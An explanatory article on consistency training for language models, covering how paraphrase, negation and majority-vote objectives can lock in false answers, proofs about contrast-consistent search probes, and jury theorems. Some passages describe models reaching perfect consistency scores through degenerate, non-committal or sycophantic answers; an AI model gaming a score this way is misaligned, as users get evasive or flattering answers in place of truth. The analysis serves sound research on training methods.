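# Consistent falsehoods and degenerate solutions in training language models for self-consistency

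## What consistency training asks of a model

Consistency training is any procedure that trains a language model to make its answers agree with each other. The answers may be to related questions or to the same question asked many times. Most versions don't require anyone to label the correct answers, which makes the training cheap to run at scale. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) points out that closely related methods already appear in the published training recipes of large models such as Llama and DeepSeek-R1. It is unclear whether such training makes a model more truthful or only makes its mistakes agree.

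When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the language model GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which is false but widely believed. The example comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Rewording the questions barely changed the tested models' truthfulness scores. Lin and colleagues took this as part of the evidence that a substantial portion of the false answers came from imitating human text rather than from odd phrasing in the questions.

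Suppose a model gives the same false answer about arthritis under every rewording anyone tries. Training it to answer all rewordings alike leaves the myth in place, because there is no disagreement to penalise. If the model had occasionally given the true answer, the training might well remove that answer because it was in the minority. The same procedure would probably improve a model that was right in eight wordings and wrong in two.

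### Scoring one answer at a time

A language model assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to an input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Sampling means drawing an answer from this distribution, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, which gives its "greedy" answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used sampling to define a strict kind of consistent falsehood. They drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error only if all 15 samples meant the same thing.

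Fine-tuning raises the probability that an existing model assigns to a set of example answers, by maximising the sum of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over pairs of inputs $x$ and desired answers $y$. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods normally judge each answer on its own, often against a gold label, which is an answer that a source outside the model has established as correct.

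Where there are no gold labels, developers can use pseudo-labels, which are model-produced answers that they treat as correct during training. In one of the seven methods that Africa and Mani tested, the model gives each answer in three formats (plain, with step-by-step reasoning, and as structured data). The method uses agreement between formats in place of human checking. It keeps an answer only if the plain version agrees with at least one of the others, and then fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept.

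Some experiments examine a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts something from them. Tan and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether an answer is correct from the activations at its last token.

### The consistency objective

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the idea most generally. It argues for training language models on self-consistency, starting from the point that many failures are invisible in any single answer. A sycophantic model, which bends its answers towards the user's opinion, may sound reasonable in every conversation. The fault appears only in a comparison of its replies to two users who asked the same question but held opposite views.

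They therefore score answers in groups. A consistency function $\phi$ takes several inputs and one sampled answer for each, and returns a number that is higher when the answers fit together better. The objective is the expected value of that number:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:n})}\left[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\right]$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the $n$ inputs and $y_{1:n}$ for the $n$ answers, and the expectation averages over the draws. The formula has no term for the right answer. In the simplest version, $\phi$ checks an if-then rule: if the inputs satisfy a relation $R$, the answers must satisfy a relation $S$. The score is 0 when the rule holds and −1 when the answers break it. A short program can compute $\phi$ in easy cases, and a second language model can act as judge in harder ones.

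Africa and Mani write the objective as a loss, the expected distance between a model's outputs, or its internal states, under two framings of an input or two ways of sampling. Writing it as a loss is mostly a difference in notation.

Four relations between answers come up again and again.

| Relation | Inputs | Answers that score 0 | Answers that score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Does knuckle cracking cause arthritis?" / "Can you get arthritis from cracking your knuckles?" | yes / yes | yes / no |
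| Negation | "Knuckle cracking causes arthritis" / "Knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis" | true / false | true / true |
| Implication | Chance that Argentina wins the World Cup / chance that it survives the group stage | 50% / 70% | 50% / 40% |
| Agreement across samples | "Does knuckle cracking cause arthritis?", sampled twice | yes / yes | yes / no |

The arthritis myth earns a perfect score in all three rows where it appears.

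Researchers have used paraphrases to test models for some time. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) defined consistency as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. They assembled 328 paraphrases covering 38 factual relations, found that every model they tried had poor consistency, and proposed an early method for training models to be more consistent.

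*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is the source of the World Cup example. It also requires that the true answers, whatever they are, satisfy a consistency rule whenever the inputs stand in the given relation. A rule that doesn't meet this condition can penalize a model for correct answers.

A consistency rule is easy to get wrong because two contradictory statements cannot both be true but can both be false. Only a statement and its exact negation must always get opposite answers. Pres and colleagues' rule is that contradictory statements must get contradictory answers. In their example of factual consistency, a model that has learned the "fact" that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. But the emperors Taishō and Shōwa came after Meiji, so the supposed fact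 is also false. The correct answers are "false" and "false", and the rule as written scores that pair −1.

### Consistent answers that are false

With a sound rule, true answers always score perfectly, because facts do not contradict one another, but false answers can score perfectly too. For example, "all bats are blind" implies "fruit bats are blind", so the rule forbids only accepting the first statement while rejecting the second. A model that accepts both gets a perfect score, even though both are false.

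| A: all bats are blind | B: fruit bats are blind | Consistent? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | 2 |
| true | false | no | 1 |
| false | true | yes | 1 |
| false | false | yes | 0 |

Three of the four combinations are consistent, but at most one can match the facts. Here it is the last, because bats can see.

Suppose a model accepts A and rejects B. It contradicts itself, and its answer on A is wrong. Rejecting A would leave it with no errors, while accepting B would leave it with two. Either change removes the contradiction and raises the score from −1 to 0, so the score doesn't favor the change that makes the model more truthful.

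Adding more questions rules out more patterns of answers but still leaves more than one. For example, ten wordings of a yes-or-no question allow 1,024 patterns, and paraphrase consistency rules out all but two: all yes and all no. Because both are consistent, the choice between them depends on the model's starting point, the exact form of the loss, or outside evidence.

### Three places the training can end

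Consistency training could make a model's answers more accurate, because models can often produce a correct answer but don't do so reliably. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answer a question correctly and then fail on a rewording with the same meaning. In many cases, a model fails on the original question and succeeds on a rewording. Training for agreement would help with such questions if it spread the correct answer to the other wordings.

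A degenerate solution scores perfectly on consistency without tracking the truth. A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent across paraphrases and repeated samples, though it would fail a negation test. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention models that drift into overly cautious answers, which avoid contradiction because they commit to so little. For this reason, they recommend against training on consistency alone. Such a model could also pass some truthfulness tests. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful by their definition. They therefore score informativeness separately.

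Entrenchment occurs when training makes a wrong answer more probable or more stable. For example, if a model gives the arthritis myth in nine samples out of ten and the true answer in the tenth, two independent samples disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the average score is −0.18. Giving the myth every time would raise the score to 0. Moving towards the truth would first lower it, to −0.5 at an even split, before raising it. Training that improves the score in small steps will therefore move the model towards the myth.

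*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that many researchers now use. The method samples answers to a question repeatedly, takes the majority answer as a pseudo-label, and rewards every sample that matches it. When the majority is wrong, the correct samples earn no reward. The wrong answer then becomes more common in the next round, wins by a larger margin, and becomes harder to correct. False majorities become sharply more common as questions get harder, so the risk is greatest where a model most needs to improve.

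Africa and Mani hypothesise that pressure for consistency should tend to suppress brittle bad behaviour, but may amplify bad behaviour that is coherent and stable.

### The case for training on consistency

Consistency is still a useful signal, because a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, and finding it takes no label. This matters most where labels are scarce or nobody knows the answer. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and rotated or mirrored the board, which cannot change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the program's evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. No human could have said what those positions were really worth, but the program must have been wrong about at least one version of each.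 Passing such a check, however, does not prove that a model's answers are correct.

Pres and colleagues add a practical argument for consistency training. Judging whether two answers agree is usually much easier than producing the right answer. A model can also generate this training signal for itself, which is attractive because developers may soon run out of easily collected human text.

There is also some reason to expect contradictions to resolve in the right direction. Return to the model that thinks all bats are blind and fruit bats are not. If it also answers correctly that fruit bats have large eyes and use them to find food, then accepting B would create fresh contradictions, and giving up A would not. The cheapest repair is the true one, because the true answer has more support among the model's other answers. (A model with a well-developed set of myths about bats would be pulled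 the other way.)

Consistency training can improve a model's accuracy on questions for which it has no labels. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model to imitate the flips of simulated, named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For 40 of the coins, the model saw only flips and never the underlying probability. The paper then used reinforcement learning to make the model's stated probabilities fit the flips it produced. On those 40 coins, the $R^2$ between stated and true probabilities rose from −0.40, worse than guessing the average every time, to 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. This gain depended on changing the stated probabilities to fit the flips, which the model had learned from accurate data. Training can also produce agreement by changing the flips to fit a wrong statement.

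The strength of the argument depends a good deal on whether a model's errors are coherent, meaning that errors on different questions follow one shared pattern. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model with no preference would put 50% of its probability on the correct version. The largest model in the main comparison, with 86 million parameters, put 59.0% on the correct version when the errors were random and 48.8% when every error followed a single false rule. The small shortfall from 50% came from the length of the answers. These models were tiny and had no consistency objective, and they did favour the correct solutions over those from one other false rule that Krestnikov tried. Still, the contrast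 fits the worry that coherent errors may not give the truth the advantage that random errors do.

Encouragingly, the errors in consistency training may be scattered more often than one would fear. Majority-vote rewards often recover most of the gain from gold-label rewards, even though a vote can only return the model's own most common answer. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attributed this to wrong votes on different questions pushing a model's parameters in unrelated directions, so that they largely cancel out over a large batch. In the five models Wilson measured, the majority vote's errors were as unrelated to each other as those of a random reward. Training on gold labels still gave better results on held-out questions.

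## Proofs about the solutions of a consistency loss

The outputs that minimize a simple consistency loss can be derived mathematically, without training a model. As in the bats example, the correct answers have the lowest possible loss, but so do false answers, often a great many of them.

### Constant and non-committal answers

One way to train for agreement across paraphrases is to penalise the difference between two answer distributions. If $x$ and $x'$ are two wordings of a question, the loss can be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

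$$D = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x')}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. Suppose a model ignores its input and answers every question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Every ratio in the sum is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the loss is zero for all wordings of all questions. The loss is also zero for a model that always answers "yes", and for any model whose answers depend only on what a question means, whatever those answers are.

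Scoring sampled answers, as in the arthritis example, also penalises a model whose answers vary between samples. The 0.7 model then averages −0.42, while the model that always answers "yes" still scores 0.

A model can also avoid penalties on contradiction by never committing to an answer. Suppose it may answer "true", "false" or "can't say", and is penalized when it calls a statement and its negation both true or both false. If it answers "can't say" to everything, it is never penalized. Similarly, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every statement obeys the rule for implication and the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

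To avoid training on consistency alone, Pres and colleagues suggest maximising a sum, $\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency score $\phi$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary objective that judges answers one at a time. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures fit to gold labels, constant and non-committal answers score worse on the labelled questions. If it instead measures closeness to an earlier version of the model, it would discourage the model from collapsing into always answering "yes", but it would also penalise the model for abandoning any myths the earlier version contained.

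### The loss of contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, dealt with the non-committal solution by adding a second term to the loss. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe on its activations. It starts from a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, $x^+$, which ends in "Yes", and $x^-$, which ends in "No". The language model processes both. The probe then converts the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true:

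$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

In this formula $\tilde\phi(x)$ stands for the activations after an adjustment, $\theta$ for the probe's weights (not the language model's parameters, as before) and $b$ for a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nobody tells the probe which text is true. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

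$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | both texts false |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | probably "yes" |
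| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | probably "no" |

Each term alone has a degenerate solution. A probe can minimize the first by assigning probability 0.5 to every statement, and the second by assigning 0 to every statement. Together the terms leave only two pairs with zero loss, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One pair classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false, so the loss cannot be used to tell which is correct.

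Burns and colleagues knew that the loss does not determine which side means "true", so in their tests they tried both readings of each trained probe and reported the more accurate one. This chooses one of two readings for a whole set of questions, which would be enough if the only alternative to the truth were its exact reverse.

### Two theorems about arbitrary answers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there are many more alternatives than that. By their first theorem, any yes-or-no feature of the questions reaches the lowest possible CCS loss.

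Let $h(q)$ be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It might be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The first term of the loss becomes

$$\left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = 0$$

and the second becomes $\min\{h(q), 1 - h(q)\}^2$, which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is 0. This probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters, and no probe can have a lower loss. (The function $\sigma$ never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come as close to zero loss as one likes.)

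With $N$ questions there are $2^N$ ways to choose $h$, and all of them give zero loss. For ten questions that makes 1,024 labellings, of which one is right about every question, one is wrong about every question, and 252 are right about exactly five. The average accuracy across all 1,024 is 50%, the same as chance. Zero loss by itself is therefore no evidence that a probe's answers are accurate.

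Training usually stops somewhat short of zero, and the second theorem covers probes with any loss. It needs a small correction to the formula. The second term of the original loss looks for probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1, which creates a bias towards low numbers. For instance, a probe that must output the same number for every text does best with 0.4, where its loss is 0.2, and not with 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the term with a symmetric one:

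$$\min\{p(x^+),\ p(x^-),\ 1 - p(x^+),\ 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$$

Now take any probe $p$ and any target classifier $g$, meaning any assignment of "yes" and "no" to the questions. Wherever the probe's answer already matches $g$, leave it alone. Wherever it doesn't, replace both probabilities by 1 minus themselves. The new first term is

$$\left[(1 - p(x^+)) - p(x^-)\right]^2 = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

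because the two brackets differ only in sign. The new second term is the minimum of the same four numbers in a different order. Neither term has changed, so the loss has not changed either.

CCS answers "yes" when the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ exceeds 0.5. The replacement, however, flips the answer because it changes an average of $a$ to $1 - a$. For example, the pair (0.8, 0.1) has an average of 0.85, while its replacement, (0.2, 0.9), has an average of 0.15. Both have a loss of 0.02. The new probe agrees with $g$ on every question, leaving aside averages of exactly 0.5.

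Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This may be a sensible way to discard failed runs, but the second theorem implies that the loss formula gives no reason to expect the lowest-loss run to be the most accurate. For any loss that a probe can reach, every classifier, accurate or not, has a probe with that same loss.

### Adding more rules

CCS applies its one rule to each question separately, so each answer can flip independently of the others. Rules that connect different questions remove many of the false solutions. If two questions mean the same thing, or opposite things, the answer to one fixes the answer to the other. Suppose such links tie 1,000 questions into 20 separate groups. Each group has exactly two consistent labellings, so the full set has $2^{20}$ (about a million) instead of $2^{1000}$. If the links join all the questions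 into one group, only two labellings remain.

Those two solutions are the correct labels and the same labels all reversed. No further rule of the same kind can distinguish them, because swapping "true" and "false" everywhere still gives opposite statements opposite labels and equivalent statements the same label.

Implication can break this symmetry. "Rex is a poodle" implies "Rex is a dog". If Rex is a beagle, the correct labels are "false" and "true". Reversing them makes Rex a poodle but not a dog, which violates the rule. Reversed labels still satisfy the rule if every implication in the set connects two true statements or two false ones, so the test needs at least one implication from a false statement to a true one.

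Burns and colleagues proposed a similar way to tell which side of their probe means "true". If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, joining them with "and" must give a false statement, so the side where the joint statement lands is the false side. Joining them with "or" must give a true statement. This works without labels, provided that the language model's activations also reflect the truth of compound statements.

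Even when some statements imply others, several consistent labellings usually remain. For example, ten statements might say that a bridge is longer than 100 metres, longer than 200 metres, and so on up to 1,000. There are 1,024 ways to label them true or false, and the implications between them ("longer than 300" implies "longer than 200") exclude all but 11. Each of the 11 fits a bridge of some possible length, and the consistency loss is zero for all of them.

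Adding more rules of logic or arithmetic would not help here, because they hold whatever the bridge's length. They can only ensure that the answers describe some possible state of the world. A rule that picked out the actual state would have to contain a fact about the bridge, which would make it a gold label. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, likewise argued that the consistency of knowledge cannot guarantee that a method has found the truth.

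### Which solution training finds

These proofs all show that false optima exist, but they don't show that training ends up at one. Farquhar and colleagues say of their own theorems that training may never reach an arbitrary probe, and that a probe of a given form may be unable to express it. When several solutions have equal loss, which one training reaches depends on inductive bias. This means everything apart from the loss that makes one solution more likely than another, including the model, the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the starting values.

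For a single question, the starting point determines the outcome, as it did in the arthritis example. If the two probabilities always add up to 1, the CCS loss is the square of the smaller one, so reducing the loss in small steps moves $p(x^+)$ from 0.6 up to 1, but from 0.4 down to 0.

A real probe uses the same weights for every question, so its path is more complicated, but the starting values still matter. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, probes that differed only in their random starting values picked up different features. The research group EleutherAI also describes the results of CCS as highly variable across runs, datasets and models.

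The form of the probe also excludes some solutions. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. For a linear probe like theirs, this rules out giving the same answer to every training question. The adjusted activations average zero in each group, so the sum inside $\sigma$ averages $b$ in both. Answering "yes" every time would require a larger sum for each "Yes" text than for its "No" partner, which is impossible when the averages are equal.

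A linear probe can fit almost any labelling unless there are many questions. If the activations have 4,096 numbers, a common size, the probe has 4,096 weights. With 2,049 questions there are 4,098 texts, and the two averages fix the sums for two of them, leaving 4,096 sums for the weights to set. Unless the activations line up in some special way, a linear probe can then produce any labelling of those questions except all "yes" and all "no", with a loss as close to zero as one likes. As the number of questions grows further, linear probes can fit a shrinking share of the possible labellings. A labelling that a probe can still fit probably follows something that the language model represents.

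### Whether truth is one of a few candidates

The best reply to the theorems is that most of the $2^N$ labellings are arbitrary, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and a language model has little reason to represent them in a simple way. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model to be consistent in the way that truth is. Farquhar and colleagues credit Burns with the further step of listing all the features that are consistent in this way and then identifying the one that represents the model's knowledge.

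If the list is short, a few gold labels can be enough to choose from it. Three well-chosen labels can pick out one candidate from eight, while picking one labelling out of $2^N$ takes $N$ labels.

Some evidence supports the reply. CCS finds accurate probes in many settings, which would be very unlikely if training picked zero-loss labellings at random. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) also reports that probes on a model's middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones.

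Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of superstitions. Any such set of beliefs can be about as consistent as knowledge, so adding more consistency rules would not remove it.

Some of these candidates would also be hard to remove with gold labels. "What most people believe" matches the truth on every question that most people get right. Only the other questions can distinguish the two, and on those a human labeller is most likely to give the myth as the answer. The reply could still be correct for a particular model, but that depends on what the model represents, which can only be determined by experiment.

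### When the model itself is trained

Consistency training usually changes the whole language model, which can express far more patterns of answers than a linear probe. The limits on the probe therefore offer little protection, and which consistent answers the model learns depends mostly on the answers it tended to give before this training.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) explicitly uses these leanings to break ties. One of its procedures sorts examples into groups that must be logically consistent. In each group, it finds the answer the model is most confident about and changes the other answers to fit. Suppose a model is 90% confident that all bats are blind and 80% confident that fruit bats are not. The procedure keeps the first answer and changes the second, so the model ends up wrong about both. If the two confidences were swapped, the procedure would correct the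 mistake.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, developed a theory of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, with each answer conditional on the ones before it:

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

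Consistent sets of answers no longer tie under this measure. A set with probability 0.3 has a coherence of −1.74, and a set with probability 0.175 has −2.51. The information that distinguishes them comes from the model's pretraining text.

Their guarantee applies to a method that balances coherence against fit to $N$ gold labels. With probability $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of the chosen answers is at least

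$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi^* + \log_2 e$$

where $\chi^*$ is the coherence of the correct answers. The less probable the truth is under the pretrained model, the larger $G$ is and the weaker the guarantee.

This is a demanding condition. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no and there are as many gold labels as questions. Ignoring the small terms, the formula guarantees more than 50% accuracy only if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model already gives the correct answers is above about 96%. Actual accuracy can be much higher than this worst-case figure. There is no guarantee without gold labels, but Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture for that case.

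High coherence doesn't exclude the false solutions either. A thousand "yes" answers in a row may score well, because each is easy to predict after the first few. If a pretrained model gives a set of myths a higher joint probability than the truth, maximising coherence will select the myths.

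## Proofs about agreement and majority votes

Agreement is often good evidence of truth. If several people who have never met describe an accident in the same way, they are probably right, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake by chance. Training on majority answers relies on a similar inference, with repeated samples from one model in place of the witnesses. The inference is sound only if the sources err independently and each is at least somewhat reliable.

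### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the earliest result of this kind in 1785. Suppose $n$ people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. If $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the number of voters grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half.

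| Accuracy of each vote | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 75.3% | 97.9% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 24.7% | 2.1% |

With more than two possible answers, a vote can be reliable even when individual voters are much less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes an extension by List and Goodin in which the correct answer only has to be more probable than each wrong one. If voters are right 30% of the time and no wrong answer attracts more than 20%, a large enough group will almost certainly choose the correct answer, but it will almost certainly choose a wrong one if a popular misconception attracts 35%.

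Jurors who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they have heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead all of them at once. If we consider one case at a time, with the evidence held fixed, the jurors' remaining differences may be unrelated, which would restore independence. But in a case with misleading evidence, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on juries describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

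A later version of the theorem allows for misleading cases. It requires only that a juror's accuracy exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger juries are still more reliable under this condition, but their accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence favors the correct verdict, plus half the probability that it favors neither verdict, instead of approaching 1.

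### Coherence and truth in epistemology

In a related debate in philosophy, coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. An old objection is that many incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent, just as any of 11 lengths for the bridge gave a consistent set of answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to the philosopher C. I. Lewis. In 1946 Lewis argued that agreement between rather unreliable witnesses can make their story highly probable, because false witnesses could have told so many other stories. But he thought each report needed some credibility of its own. In 1985 Laurence BonJour replied that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", as long as the witnesses are independent.

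Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, supports Lewis under the usual definition of independence. Let $A$ be the claim, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports that $A$ is true. If the reports are independent once we know whether $A$ is true, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \cdot \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \cdot \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}$$

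If a report is worthless alone, a witness is equally likely to make it whether $A$ is true or false. The ratio of those two probabilities is then 1, so any number of such reports leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged. Suppose instead that each witness affirms $A$ with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each ratio is 1.5. Starting from even odds, two agreeing reports raise the probability of $A$ to 69%, and 11 raise it to 99%. But if the second witness copies the first, the second report adds nothing.

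Lewis's argument also requires that wrong witnesses tend to give different answers. Any two wrong witnesses agree on a yes-or-no question, and many will agree on an open question too if everyone has heard the arthritis myth.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true. Suppose one person tells you that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims fit together badly until a third person adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they are less likely to all be true, because the larger set includes both original claims and adds another.

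Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson answered that this comparison leaves out the reports themselves. The third person's report is new evidence that may make the first two more believable. They constructed a case in which the larger set was both more coherent and more probable once they took all the reports into account.

Stronger negative results followed. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) found two sets of three claims, one of which is more likely to be true when the witnesses reporting them have low reliability, and the other when reliability is higher. So whichever set a measure of coherence ranks higher, that set is less probable at some level of reliability. Olsson (2005) reached a similar conclusion from two witnesses who report the same thing. Both results assume that the witnesses are independent and individually have some credibility, conditions that ought to favour coherence.

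Some philosophers dispute the assumptions. Michael Huemer rejects the usual definition of independence, and others argue that a fair comparison should hold more things fixed. The results also rule out only a guarantee that higher coherence brings higher probability. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the two went together in most cases for almost all of the established measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence summarises the more favourable findings as showing that coherence can boost existing credibility but cannot create it from nothing.

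### One model sampled many times

Repeated samples from a language model seem at first to meet Condorcet's conditions unusually well. If the question and sampling settings stay fixed, each answer is a separate random draw from the same distribution. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found that the dependence between attempts at the same problem was close to zero.

However, the model's accuracy varies from question to question. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and each sample is right with probability 0.9 on 40 of them and 0.4 on the other 60. A single sample is then right 60% of the time. For an accuracy of 0.6, Condorcet's formula predicts that a vote of 101 samples will be right 97.9% of the time. The vote will actually be right only 41% of the time, because it gets almost all of the 40 easier questions right but about 2% of the others.

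| Samples per question | Accuracy on this test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 101 | 41% |
| Limit | 40% |

The formula fails because the samples are independent only within a question. Across the whole test, if one sample is right, the question is more likely to be one of the easier ones, so the next sample is more likely to be right too. All the samples share the same model and question, just as all the jurors heard the same evidence.

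The limit, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling, is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Voting helps if that share is higher than the accuracy of a single sample, as it often is, and hurts if it is lower.

A thousand samples from a model are closer to one witness questioned a thousand times than to a thousand witnesses. We can use them to measure very precisely how often the model gives each answer. Once we know that, more samples provide no further evidence about whether the most common answer is true.

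### Sampling noise and wrong favourites

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority vote into two parts. They consider a question with two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of independent samples, each correct with probability $\rho$. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the winner of the vote differs from the most probable answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

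$$U = (1-B)V + B(1-V) = B + (1-2B)V$$

If the most probable answer is right, the vote is wrong only when sampling noise changes the winner, so $U = V$. If the most probable answer is wrong, the vote is right only when noise changes the winner, so $U = 1 - V$. With 101 samples, $V$ is 2.1% for both $\rho = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.4$, but $U$ is 2.1% for $\rho = 0.6$ and 97.9% for $\rho = 0.4$.

The noise shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows:

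$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

This bound is loose when the vote has few samples. At $\rho = 0.6$ with 101 samples, it gives 13%, while the true value is 2.1%. But with 1,001 samples, the bound falls to about two in a billion.

A majority vote needs far more samples when the top two answers are almost equally likely. By the same bound, 150 samples are enough to keep the noise below 5% when the answers are split 60 to 40, but a split of 51 to 49 takes about 15,000. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms (2025)* finds that, for questions with more than two possible answers, the number of samples needed also grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in probability between the two most likely answers.

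Taking more samples does not change $B$. If $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on every question, Wang and colleagues prove that the average error of the vote lies within $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$ of the share of questions on which the most probable answer is wrong. In the 100-question example that share is 60%, and taking more samples raises the error toward it.

The proof covers only two possible answers, but its main conclusion also holds for more. When the most probable answer is wrong, a vote that doesn't select it may select another wrong answer. The error is then at least $1 - V$, and it still approaches 1 as the noise disappears.

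### Why votes cannot reveal a false majority

Suppose a model answers "yes" to two questions in 90% of samples, but "yes" is correct for only one of them. The votes on both questions have the same distribution, so no statistic computed from them, such as the winning margin or the spread of the minority answers, can show which majority is false. Wang and colleagues therefore say that this part of the error cannot generally be identified without external supervision. In their training method, they use the size of the majority only to judge whether a new set of samples would produce the same winner.

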